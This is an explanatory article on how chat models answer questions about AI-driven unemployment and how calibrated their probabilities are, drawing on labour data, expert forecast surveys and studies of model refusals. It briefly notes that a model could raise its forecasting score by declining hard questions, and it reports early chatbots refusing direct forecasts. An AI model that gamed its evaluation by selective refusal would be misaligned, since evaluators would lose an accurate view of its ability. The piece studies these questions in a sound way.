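# How language models answer questions about AI-driven unemployment, and how well calibrated their stated uncertainty is

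## What is being asked, and what is a calibrated answer?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict what comes next in a passage. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chat services built on such models. People ask them whether artificial intelligence will take their jobs, whether it will leave large numbers of people unemployed, and what their children should study in response. A model may decline to predict, answer vaguely, set out what various economists think, or give a probability. Researchers can directly check only the probability against later events, and much of the research on how far to trust such answers depends on that check.

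A user who asks "Will AI cause mass unemployment?" has not specified a country, date or threshold for "mass", and a sensible reader could interpret the question in at least five ways.

### Five questions in one

The user may want to know whether AI has already eliminated jobs. Answering that takes evidence rather than a forecast, but the evidence is hard to get because it requires comparing the economy with what it would have been without AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an October 2025 update to an international expert review, several studies had found no discernible effect on total employment or wages. Others had found falling employment in particular areas, such as translation and perhaps among young workers in AI-intensive roles. In December 2026 Bill Adams, chief US economist at Fifth Third Commercial Bank, said "The AI Jobspocalypse this is not" in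 the Missoula Current's *Job gains shrivel in November as people flee labor market*, though he allowed that AI was restraining hiring in some industries and creating jobs in others.

An answer based only on layoffs would miss cases where AI leads a company to hire less. In the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026), Ryan Close, who runs the Chicago cocktail-machine maker Bartesian, said he was limiting hiring because AI apps now do tasks such as forecasting. Senior executives made up half his staff five years ago and make up a tenth now, but he plans no layoffs.

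The question can also mean which occupations AI could affect most. Researchers answer this with exposure scores, which estimate the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. A high score is not a forecast of job loss, since a bookkeeper who works twice as fast may keep the job.

Some questions call for a forecast, such as what the unemployment rate will be in 2030. To score a forecast, someone has to decide in advance what will count as the answer. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) pairs each yes-or-no statement with a resolution rule that names the deciding source. One question is whether the first estimate of UK growth for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter, and the Office for National Statistics release of 13 August settles it.

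The words "first estimate" matter because a later figure can change the answer. CBS News reported a US unemployment rate of 4.6% for November 2025 in *Employers added 64,000 jobs in November, but unemployment rate jumps*. A year later, ConsumerAffairs gave 4.5% for the same month in *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs*, presumably after a routine revision. A question about whether the rate reached 4.6% would resolve as yes on the earlier figure but no on the later one.

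A forecast of the unemployment rate also doesn't cover how much of any change AI causes. Samuel Tombs of Pantheon Macroeconomics, whom the Los Angeles Times also interviewed, expects US job growth to slow to 50,000 a month in the first half of 2027, and he blames both higher interest rates and companies' use of AI. Even if his forecast is right, the job growth figure will not show how much of the slowdown AI caused.

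Some users mean something conditional: what would happen to unemployment *if* AI advanced fast? According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the January edition of the same review, economists disagree about labour effects largely because they expect different speeds of AI progress and of automation. The conditional and the plain forecast can differ widely without any inconsistency. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model gives unemployment above 10% a 40% chance if progress is fast and a 3% chance otherwise, and gives fast progress a 20% chance. Its overall probability is then

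$$0.2 \times 0.40 + 0.8 \times 0.03 = 0.104,$$

or about 10%. One user could get 40% and another 10% from the same model, and both figures would be correct reports of the same view. If fast progress never comes, nobody will be able to score the 40%.

Finally, the user may be asking "Will I lose my job?" A national unemployment rate is little help in answering this. The answer depends on the employer's finances, the user's tasks and whether the user would move to other work. The model has to guess most of this unless the user supplies it.

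### Job losses, unemployment and participation

"Mass unemployment" sounds like another name for mass job loss, but official statistics treat the two separately. The US unemployment rate comes from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *How the Government Measures Unemployment*, sorts civilians aged 16 and over, apart from those living in institutions, into three groups. Anybody who did any paid work in the survey week is employed. People without a job are unemployed only if they actively looked for one in the previous four weeks and could have started work; workers waiting for recall from a layoff count as well. Everybody else is outside the labour force. That includes students, retired people and "discouraged workers", who want a job and have looked within the past year but have given up, for instance because they believe there is nothing for them.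 Two rates follow from the counts:

$$\text{unemployment rate} = \frac{\text{unemployed}}{\text{employed} + \text{unemployed}}$$

$$\text{participation rate} = \frac{\text{employed} + \text{unemployed}}{\text{adult population}}$$

A person who loses a job and stops looking therefore leaves the labour force without ever raising the count of unemployed. Imagine a town of 1,000 adults in which AI eliminates 20 jobs:

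| Invented case | Employed | Unemployed | Unemployment rate | Participation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the losses | 595 | 25 | 4.0% | 62.0% |
| All 20 look for new work | 575 | 45 | 7.3% | 62.0% |
| All 20 stop looking | 575 | 25 | 4.2% | 60.0% |
| All 20 stop looking, and so do 5 people who were already unemployed | 575 | 20 | 3.4% | 59.5% |

The town loses the same 20 jobs each time. In the last row its unemployment rate is lower than before AI arrived.

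The US figures for November 2026 moved in a similar direction, on a far smaller scale. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, but the unemployment rate fell from 4.1% to 4% because the labour force shrank by 178,000. IBTimes UK reported the decline in *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%*, along with a drop in participation from 61.9% to 61.8%. The Missoula Current reported that Ariane Curtis of Capital Economics told clients the rate had fallen "largely for the wrong reasons".

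That month's data do not establish why people left the labor force, so it would be a mistake to attribute their departure to AI or discouragement. The Los Angeles Times pointed to retiring baby boomers and tighter immigration as reasons fewer people were competing for work, and ConsumerAffairs reported that the number of discouraged workers had dropped by 120,000, to 328,000. The participation rate captures departures that the unemployment rate misses, but it also falls when people retire by choice.

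Unemployment can also rise while employment grows, as it did in November 2025, when employers added 64,000 jobs. An analyst cited by CBS News attributed the rise in unemployment to more people starting to look for work. AI could raise unemployment without reducing the total demand for labour. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) explains that displaced workers need time to find new openings, and are unemployed in the meantime if the labour market matches them too slowly.

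### Four kinds of answer

Replies are usually one of four kinds, or a mix of several, whichever question the user had in mind. The example lines are invented.

- A refusal declines to make the forecast asked for: "I can't predict what will happen to the job market."
- A hedge weakens a claim in words, without putting a number on the doubt: "AI may well lead to considerable job losses in some sectors."
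- A balanced answer sets out several positions and endorses none: "Some economists expect widespread displacement, while others expect new jobs to replace the old ones."
- A credence is a probability stated for a claim: "I put the chance that US unemployment passes 10% in any month before 2031 at 7%."

"May well" could mean a probability of 30% or 80%, so hardly any outcome could show that the hedge was wrong. A balanced answer can be checked against what economists believe, but it contains no forecast of its own. The refusal can't be scored, and refusals can also distort a model's average score. When Wang and colleagues put 287 questions to agents built on recent models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol declined some of them, mostly political ones, and the researchers scored each run only on the questions it had answered. In principle, a model could raise its average under this method by skipping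 hard questions.

Numerical answers can be evasive too. A model that gives 50% to every question states a credence each time but tells the user nothing. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for testing and training forecasting models, warns in its forecasting prompt that "overconfidence and reflexive hedging" both lower the score. Hedging here presumably means moving probabilities toward the middle of the scale rather than using vague wording.

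### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 20% of the claims it gives a 20% chance should come true. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, not of a single one. If a forecaster gives a 7% chance that unemployment will pass 10% in 2029, and it does, that will not prove the forecaster miscalibrated, because events with a 7% chance sometimes happen. The user can only judge the forecaster's calibration by its record on many other questions.

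Weather forecasters worked on calibration long before chat models existed. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) compared 85 rain forecasts with the weather that followed. When forecasters had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained about half the time. They were overconfident, and Brier advised adjusting the scale.

The same paper introduced the score that now carries his name. In its modern form the Brier score is the mean squared gap between each stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

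$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and zero is perfect. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so his own figures are twice as large as those on today's scale.) The squaring gives the score a useful property. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability $q$ but states $p$, its expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2.$$

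The forecaster's stated probability doesn't affect the first term on the right. The second term reaches its minimum of zero when $p$ equals $q$, so forecasters do best by stating the probability they actually hold. Statisticians call any score with this property a proper scoring rule. Brier wanted this property because forecasters under other systems could do better by "playing the system" than by studying the weather.

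Suppose forecasters are asked about 50 events, of which 10 happen. A forecaster who says 20% every time has a squared error of 0.64 on the 10 that happened and 0.04 on the 40 that did not, which averages to 0.16. One who says 50% every time gets 0.25 whatever happens. The 20% forecaster is perfectly calibrated and has the better score, but cannot tell which events will happen. Now suppose two other forecasters both pick out the same 10 events as likely, and 6 of those happen, compared with 4 of the remaining 40.

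| Forecasts on 50 questions, 10 of which come true | Average calibration gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on every question | 0.30 | 0.250 |
| 20% on every question | 0 | 0.160 |
| 90% on the 10 likely ones, 0% on the other 40 | 0.14 | 0.146 |
| 60% on the 10 likely ones, 10% on the other 40 | 0 | 0.120 |

The calibration gap here is the difference between the stated probability and the share that came true, averaged over all the questions. Wang and colleagues report a version of it, the expected calibration error, alongside the Brier score, because a forecaster can be good at separating likely events from unlikely ones and still be overconfident. For example, the forecaster who says 90% or 0% gets a better Brier score than the calibrated forecaster who always says 20%, but a user who took the 0% forecasts at face value would be wrong four times.

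Meteorologists accordingly split the Brier score into three parts. Reliability measures miscalibration, resolution measures how well the forecasts separate cases that turn out differently, and the third part depends only on how evenly the outcomes divide. Zhu and Ebert note that statistical correction can repair reliability but cannot improve resolution. Correcting the overconfident forecasts in the table by relabelling 90% as 60% and 0% as 10% would lower their score from 0.146 to 0.120. Relabelling could not improve the resolution of the forecaster who always says 20%, because that forecaster gives every question the same probability.

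A Brier score is hard to interpret without the base rate, which is the share of questions that resolved as yes. Li, Li and Cong (*Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, 2026) tested models without web search on questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. On recent questions, four Claude models (Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, Opus 4.1 and 4.6) scored between 0.183 and 0.192, better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. But always answering with the base rate would have scored 0.216, so a forecaster could have made more than half of that improvement without reading the questions. This comparison is a little harsh on the models, since no forecaster knows the exact base rate of a question set in advance. The problem is worse for mass unemployment caused by AI, because there is no set of past cases from which to estimate a base rate.

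### How a chat model learns to answer

Whether a model refuses, hedges or states a number depends a good deal on its training, which happens in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment across a very large amount of text. A pretrained model can continue text but does not yet converse. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

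Next, developers fine-tune the model on instructions. It still predicts text, but its examples are now questions followed by good answers, so it learns to reply. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare answers and choose the ones they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, then adjust the chat model so that its answers score highly. Unlike instruction fine-tuning, RLHF also shows the model which answers to avoid. Lambert credits RLHF with much of the warmth and polish that users expect, but warns that the reward is at best a stand-in for what people want.

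That weakness affects forecasts because a person comparing two answers about unemployment in 2030 can judge which is clearer or more considerate, but cannot yet know which probability is better. Developers now also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. A program can also score forecasts on questions with known outcomes, using a proper scoring rule as the reward.

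## What do economists and forecasters expect AI to do to employment?

We cannot yet score a language model's forecast for 2030, but we can compare it with the forecasts of economists and experienced forecasters. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked five groups the same questions about the US economy in 2030 and 2050: 69 academic economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Respondents took about eight hours on average, so their answers are more considered than those in an opinion poll.

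Also, only 147 of the 4,866 invited experts (about 3%) finished the survey. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues corrected for this by giving some answers more weight, which made the long-range forecasts of labor force participation noticeably more extreme. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary for general readers, describes the 69 as "leading economists", but only two of them came from the researchers' list of well-known names.

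### Three scenarios for 2030

Respondents assigned probabilities totaling 100% to three descriptions of what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. With moderate progress, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people do. With rapid progress, it surpasses people at most mental and physical work. An ability counted only if the AI was as cheap and reliable as a human. The researchers also reminded respondents that companies might be slow to use these abilities.

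For each economic figure, respondents gave one forecast taking everything into account and another for each scenario. Comparing these forecasts can show whether a forecaster's answers are consistent.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability: slow | 38.6% | 38.1% | 45.0% | 40.8% |
| Average probability: moderate | 47.4% | 45.9% | 42.4% | 41.0% |
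| Average probability: rapid | 14.0% | 16.1% | 12.6% | 18.1% |
| Participation 2030 | 61.0% | 61.3% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| Participation 2030 if rapid | 59.3% | 60.0% | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| Participation 2050 | 58.3% | 59.7% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| Participation 2050 if rapid | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 58.0% |
| Unemployment 2030 | 5.0% | 4.8% | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| Unemployment 2030 if rapid | 6.0% | 7.0% | 6.0% | 5.4% |
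| Unemployment 2050 if rapid | 6.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.0% |

The forecasts are medians, and "AI experts" combines the industry and policy groups, as the paper usually does. The figures come from the paper's tables, which differ from its charts by a few tenths of a point in places. At the start of 2025, labor force participation was 62.6% and unemployment was 4%.

The average economist gives moderate or rapid AI progress a 61% chance, yet the median economist expects only small changes by 2030. Many wrote that new technologies spread slowly, citing electricity, cars and personal computers, which all took decades to noticeably raise productivity. They weighed workers replaced by AI against new occupations and an ageing population when forecasting labour force participation. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may also have stuck too closely to the historical data, which the survey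 page displayed prominently.

### A large fall in work with little unemployment

If AI progresses rapidly, the median economist expects labor force participation to fall from 62% in February 2026 to 55% in 2050. In the slow scenario, the forecast for 2050 is 59.2%. Karger and colleagues use the 4.2-point difference between the scenarios to estimate AI's part in the decline. With about 270 million people aged 16 and over, that is about 11 million people, which they round to 10 million.

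The paper's "lost jobs" figure counts people who leave the labour force, some of whom might leave willingly. One economist wrote that AI could "make us so wealthy that people prefer leisure". The researchers acknowledge that the two scenarios could also differ in ways unrelated to AI.

In the same scenario the economists' unemployment forecast is only 6%. The share of adults with a job combines the two rates:

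$$\text{employed share} = \text{participation rate} \times (1 - \text{unemployment rate})$$

In November 2026, when participation was 61.8% and unemployment was 4%, about 59% of adults were in work. The economists' median forecasts for 2050 after rapid progress are 55% participation and 6% unemployment, which would put about 52% of adults in work. That figure is only approximate because it multiplies two medians, but it shows that a user who wanted to know whether people will still have work would learn little from the unemployment forecast alone.

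The Congressional Budget Office, which makes economic projections for the US legislature, expects labour force participation to average 62.1% in 2046–2050, nearly 4 points above the economists' overall forecast of 58.3%. The economists forecast only 59.2% even if AI progress is slow, so most of the gap must come from something other than faster AI progress, probably different assumptions about ageing and immigration. A language model whose forecast is close to the budget office's therefore doesn't necessarily predict a smaller effect from AI than the economists do.

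All these median forecasts are very uncertain. The median economist's 80% interval for labor force participation in 2050 runs from 50% to 65%, and from 45.5% to 61% if AI progress is rapid.

### Do the experts disagree about AI or about economics?

The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* attributed much of economists' disagreement to different expectations about the speed of AI progress and automation. Karger and colleagues tested a similar idea. They fitted a probability distribution to each respondent's forecasts, then split the total variance in an outcome $Y$, such as participation in 2050, according to the scenario $S$:

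$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid S)\right] + \operatorname{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S]\right)$$

The first term is the variation that would remain if everybody knew which scenario would occur. The second is the variation between scenarios. The researchers then divided each term into each forecaster's own uncertainty and disagreement among forecasters.

The economists' own uncertainty accounts for about 60% of the variance in forecasts of labor force participation in 2050. Disagreement about what would happen within a given scenario accounts for nearly 40%, and disagreement about how likely each scenario is accounts for only 0.2%. This suggests that two economists could agree completely about how capable AI will be and still give very different forecasts for jobs.

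The 0.2% figure probably understates how much the pace of AI matters. Two respondents who both expect "rapid" progress may have different AI capabilities in mind, and the method would count that as disagreement about economics. The calculation also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts some disagreement about which of those is more likely as disagreement about economics too.

A later survey supports the main result, though. In February and March 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked a different sample some of the same questions. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% probability, compared with 10% in the first survey, but again forecast labor force participation of 55% in 2050 if it happened. The panel's overall forecast for 2050 was higher, at 60%.

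### Forecasts of the number of jobs

Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* has questions directly about employment. Anybody can submit forecasts on the Metaculus website, which combines them into a median that gives recent ones more weight. Five professional forecasters with strong records also take part and explain their reasoning. The figures below are from 18 October 2026.

| Change in US employment since 2025 | Median | Middle half of the forecast | Forecasters |
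|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | −0.04% | −1.9% to +1.6% | 39 |
| 2030 | −0.7% | −6.0% to +3.2% | 38 |
| 2035 | −3.3% | −12.8% to +3.5% | 53 |
| 2035, if AI progress stagnates | −0.8% | −6.5% to +4.3% | 40 |

The hub's main page gave somewhat different headline figures (+1% for 2027, −0.5% for 2030 and −4% for 2035), presumably because nobody had updated them. A chat model that looked up the forecast could report either set.

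The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment will grow by about 3% over a decade. Metaculus treats this as a baseline with little or no effect from AI, which would make AI responsible for the gap of more than 6 percentage points between the bureau's projection and Metaculus's forecast for 2035. But Metaculus forecasters still expect employment to fall by 0.8% if AI stays at roughly its 2026 level, so further progress in AI accounts for only about 2.5 points of the gap. The rest could come from companies adopting existing AI, or from forecasters being more pessimistic than the bureau about other things.

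Even that split is unreliable, because different people answered the different questions. For example, the forecast for employment in 2030 is −1.4% if the economy grows, which is worse than the unconditional forecast of −0.7%. The reverse would be expected, since recessions usually reduce employment. Metaculus reports that its past forecasts have been well calibrated, but notes that these questions concern a more distant future than most of the questions in that record.

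Metaculus forecasters expect bigger changes for some workers than for the workforce as a whole. Their median forecast for 2035 is 11% fewer software developers than in 2025 and 13% more registered nurses. They expect unemployment among new graduates to rise to 10.3% in 2030 and 11.8% in 2035.

### Amodei's warning and the sceptics

The best-known warning about new graduates came from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes Claude. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The five years end in May 2030, but because Amodei said "could" and gave no probability, low unemployment then wouldn't strictly prove him wrong.

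Most of Karger and colleagues' respondents consider such a rise unlikely by 2030. The median economist gives a 10% chance that unemployment will exceed 7.8% that year. Assuming rapid AI progress raises that threshold to 9.9%, just short of Amodei's lower figure. But a quarter of the AI experts give at least a 10% chance to unemployment above 10.5%, which is within Amodei's range, without assuming any particular scenario. The survey also did not cover the years before 2030, so its forecasts could miss a temporary spike.

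Economists expect young people to face higher unemployment, but a much milder effect than Amodei described. They forecast that unemployment among 20-to-24-year-olds will rise from 7.9% in early 2025 to 9.5% in 2030, or to 11% if AI progresses rapidly. They expect business and analytical occupations to make up 21% of the labour force in 2030, up slightly from 20.4% in 2025, and they don't expect rapid progress to lower that share.

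Some economists expect AI to have little effect on the economy. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that it would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, because most of the tasks it can help with are low in value or too hard to automate reliably. He was forecasting output rather than jobs, but AI that does so little of the economy's work can't replace many workers either.

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* describes research that assumes AI can do virtually all knowledge work more cheaply than people. Under that assumption, wages could collapse in many sectors and unemployment could be severe. When the report appeared in 2024, economists regarded such scenarios as "relatively fringe".

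Even if AI could do that work, companies would need time to replace people with it. One forecaster quoted by Metaculus gives the example of photographic film processors, whose technology was more or less obsolete by 2010 but whose number didn't fall by half until 2015. Another expects the delay to end by 2035 and predicts "mass unemployment, relative to our standard of ~4%".

### What the labour data show by late 2026

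Eighteen months after Amodei's warning, US unemployment was 4%, which shows no sign of mass unemployment. But labor force participation has fallen faster than many forecasters expected. By November 2026 it was 61.8%, already halfway from its early 2025 level to the economists' median forecast for 2030, and below the 62% that superforecasters and the public had forecast for that year. Retirement and tighter immigration may explain much of the decline, so it is weak evidence about AI's effect.

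The strongest evidence that AI is affecting employment concerns young workers. In 2025 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers, while older workers saw little change. In an August 2026 update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, the same economists estimated that young people's employment in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

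Researchers disagree about whether AI caused the decline. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar drop among young workers in Denmark, but it was no larger at companies that had adopted generative AI. This suggests something else, such as weaker demand in the same industries, could be responsible. Gimbel and colleagues found that the mix of occupations in the US had stayed broadly stable. Karger and colleagues, who review these studies, report that Davis (2026) found that employment in highly exposed sectors had lagged the rest of the economy since late 2022, but that wages there had not fallen.

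These findings are compatible because young workers in a few occupations are too small a part of the labour force to move the national rate much, and companies that hire fewer beginners can keep paying experienced staff well. A chat model can correctly say both that AI has had no clear effect on total employment and that young people in exposed jobs are doing worse. It would go too far if it said that AI has been *shown* to cause the decline.

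### How far apart can two informed answers be?

The survey's percentiles can be used to estimate a rough probability for a question like "Will US unemployment be above 10% in 2030?" Suppose the upper half of the median economist's forecast follows a normal curve. The 90th percentile is then 1.28 standard deviations above the median, so a median of 5.0% and a 90th percentile of 7.8% imply a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. Unemployment of 10% is 2.3 standard deviations above the median, and the chance of exceeding it is about 1%. The same calculation gives 3% for the AI experts, 5% for the superforecasters and 9% for economists who assume rapid progress. These estimates are probably all a little low, since unemployment can rise much further in a bad recession than a normal curve allows.

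Any answer from 1% to somewhat above 10% would be within the range of informed opinion, if that range includes the most worried quarter of AI experts. An answer of 40% would be justified only if there were a reason to think nearly all the groups surveyed are wrong, or if the answer were conditional on something more drastic than the rapid scenario.

The range of forecasts widens quickly after 2030. For 2035, a language model could answer that there will be 3% more jobs than in 2025 and match the official projection, or 10% fewer and still fall within the middle half of the Metaculus forecast.

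## Do chat models decline, hedge or give a number?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have asked many chat models about AI-driven job loss and sorted their replies into refusals, hedges, balanced answers and probabilities. This gap matters because users can compare a model's answer with the range of informed opinion only if the answer includes a probability. The closest large study asked 241 models about human extinction, but its prompt required them to give a number. The only trials on job loss are small, and companies and journalists ran most of them.

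### What a study of the job question would have to record

*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) covers about 250,000 conversations with AI. In 17,004 of them (6.8%), users asked about AI's effect on work or gave opinions on it. The researchers rated how optimistic those users were on a five-level scale, and 63% of the conversations fell in the two most optimistic levels, with 2% in the two least optimistic. The ratings cover what the users wrote, not the models' replies.

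One reason for the gap may be that researchers tend to study the parts of an answer separately. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), which tests how well models communicate risk, notes that earlier evaluations generally looked at only hedging, stated confidence or refusal, often with few models. But a single reply about jobs can contain all three. A model might say that nobody can predict the labor market, then summarize the views of two schools of economists, and finally give an estimate of 15%. A researcher who coded only the opening would record a refusal, while one who searched only for numbers would record a probability estimate. A useful study would code all three elements separately in each reply and note whether the number answers the user's question.

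Such a study would also need to ask the question in several ways. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) made 11,528 calls to eight models to measure their preferences. The researchers classified every reply as a valid answer, deflection, hedge, refusal or technical failure before scoring any. When the question asked outright for an exchange rate between two outcomes, 71.9% of replies were valid and 8.6% were refusals. With a more qualitative format, 92.3% were valid. The same models looked more or less evasive depending on the format, so a refusal rate measured with one kind of question is a poor guide to the rate with another. A study of job loss would need at least an open question of the kind users type ("Will AI cause mass unemployment?"), a question with a country, date and threshold, and the same question with an explicit request for a probability.

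Refusals can also be hard to spot. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) offers a general scheme for coding refusals and applies it to 16 models. None of the models hedged in the coded refusals, so a model that declines usually does so firmly. But the refusal was only implicit in 22–34% of the non-compliant replies from Qwen models, and 67% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro contained some alternative to what the user had requested. Similarly, a balanced answer to someone who wanted a probability seems helpful but omits the forecast, and a coder looking for phrases like "I can't" would not notice the omission.

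The researchers would also have to record the exact model version, the date, the reasoning setting and whether the model could search the web, since a model that finds the Metaculus forecast may simply repeat it. They would need the system prompt too, which is the instructions a chat service places before the user's message. They should ask every model each question several times, each time in a new conversation. If the first reply contains no number, they should ask for one, as many users would, and code the second reply separately.

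### Early chat models often refused

In mid-2023, ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 refused to forecast unemployment when researchers asked directly. Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, asked both models to predict US inflation, unemployment and economic growth in the second quarter of 2022, after the models' training data ended in September 2021. Two research assistants sent each prompt 50 times to each model, and both models refused to make any prediction.

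The same models gave no forecast when asked directly, but produced monthly figures when the prompt asked for a scene in which Jerome Powell, then head of the US central bank, reads them out in a speech. Refusals were less consistent on lighter subjects. When Pham and Cunningham asked ChatGPT-4 who would win the 2022 Oscar for Best Actor, it declined in almost half of the trials and named several actors in another 26%.

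Other studies from those years found similar behavior on different subjects. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) gave a range of models ambiguous moral choices. Each prompt included rules for how to answer, but some models still refused. One refusal from the model behind the free version of ChatGPT read, "As an AI language model, I cannot answer this question," though most of that model's refusals referred to the scenario in the prompt. In *My Answer is C* (2024), Llama2-7b-Chat, a small chat model from Meta, refused 51.4% of a set of opinion-survey questions. It refused more than any other model tested, including those from the French company Mistral.

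*My Answer is C* also varied how strictly the prompt required models to follow the answer format. All the models except Llama2-7b-Chat refused most often under the loosest instructions. A user's casual question constrains the format even less, so a study with a strict prompt will probably find fewer refusals than users encounter.

### 241 models and one question about extinction

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, used about as strict a prompt as possible. It asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The wording came from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which allowed a direct comparison with human answers. The models had to supply four things:

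- a best estimate between 0 and 1
- a lower and an upper bound, such that the model was 90% confident that the probability lay between them
- the most likely cause, chosen from malicious use, an AI race, organizational failures and loss of control over AI
- an explanation of at most 150 words

The prompt required models to reply only in JSON, a structured text format that programs can read, and included a template with a space for each number. It had no option to decline.

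Kauk sent this prompt through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many developers. He queried each model at every reasoning setting it offered. These settings control how much a model reasons in writing before it answers. The models had no system prompt or web access. Kauk made 3,330 calls on 6 November 2026, five for each of the 666 combinations of model and setting, at a total cost of about $35. The final analysis covers 241 models from 33 developers.

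Nearly all the replies contained a number. Of the 3,330 calls, 3,220 (96.7%) returned a valid answer with an estimate, both bounds, a cause and an explanation. Another 70 failed for technical reasons, 36 returned no usable JSON, and 4 had missing or invalid values. Kauk does not report how many of the last two groups were refusals, but all 40 together make up only 1.2% of the calls. A valid answer could still be evasive, since a model that gave 10% and then wrote in its explanation that the figure was meaningless would have passed.

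This is very different from how ChatGPT answered in 2023, but the contrast doesn't show how much the models themselves have changed. The prompts and subjects were different, and only about 2% of the models in Kauk's study date from before June 2024. Nobody seems to have asked old and new models the same question about unemployment. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol also still declined some of the forecasting questions that Wang and colleagues gave them.

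### The models agreed far more closely than the researchers

The models gave similar estimates, each the average of five runs at the model's default setting. The estimates of the 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question in 2023 varied more.

| Stated probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | 241 models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
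| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation (percentage points) | 4.6 | 23.0 |

The models' median probability is twice the researchers', but their mean is lower, because a minority of researchers gave very high probabilities and hardly any model did.

Part of the difference in spread comes from the method. Averaging five runs smooths out a model's random variation, whereas each researcher answered once. Kauk reports a statistic, the intraclass correlation, that makes it possible to estimate how much this matters. For single answers it was

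$$\frac{\text{variance between models}}{\text{variance between models} + \text{variance between runs}} = 0.54,$$

where "models" means combinations of a model and a reasoning setting. So 46% of the variance in single answers came from putting the same question to the same model again. If the same ratio holds at the default settings, the standard deviation for single runs would be about 5.8 points instead of 4.6. That is still only a quarter of the researchers' 23.

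By the same rough calculation, a typical model's answers would vary from run to run with a standard deviation of nearly 4 percentage points, so a user who was told 10% could easily have been told 6% or 14%. The cause given also varied across the five runs in 28% of the combinations.

The agreement does not represent 241 separate opinions, because the models learned from much of the same text, including published surveys on this question. Of their explanations, 18% mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by later training. A user who heard "about 10%" from five chat services might reasonably think that the experts agree, but the experts' own answers range from 0% to 100%.

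More expensive models gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for models priced at $0.03 per million input tokens (word fragments) to 13.2% for those priced at $16. Price is an imperfect proxy for capability here. Models from Chinese developers gave somewhat higher estimates than American ones, though an overall test for differences by region fell just short of statistical significance. Newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, but they agreed more with one another. The standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 among those released from then on.

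### More reasoning gave wider intervals

The reasoning setting barely affected the best estimates, and the differences could be due to chance. By Kauk's figures, a model that gave 10% at medium reasoning would give about 10.6% at the maximum, and about the same with no reasoning.

With more reasoning, the models gave the same best guess but wider intervals, mostly because the upper bound rose to include worse outcomes. Compared with medium reasoning, the upper bound was 1.5 percentage points lower without reasoning and 2.7 points higher with maximum reasoning. The lower bound was half a point higher without reasoning.

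We can't tell from these intervals whether a wider one reflects real doubt, so width alone is not evidence of proper humility. The event can happen only once, and the question has no end date. Even if somebody could observe the outcome, neither extinction nor survival would show whether the "true" probability had been between, say, 3% and 25%.

### How much of this applies to unemployment

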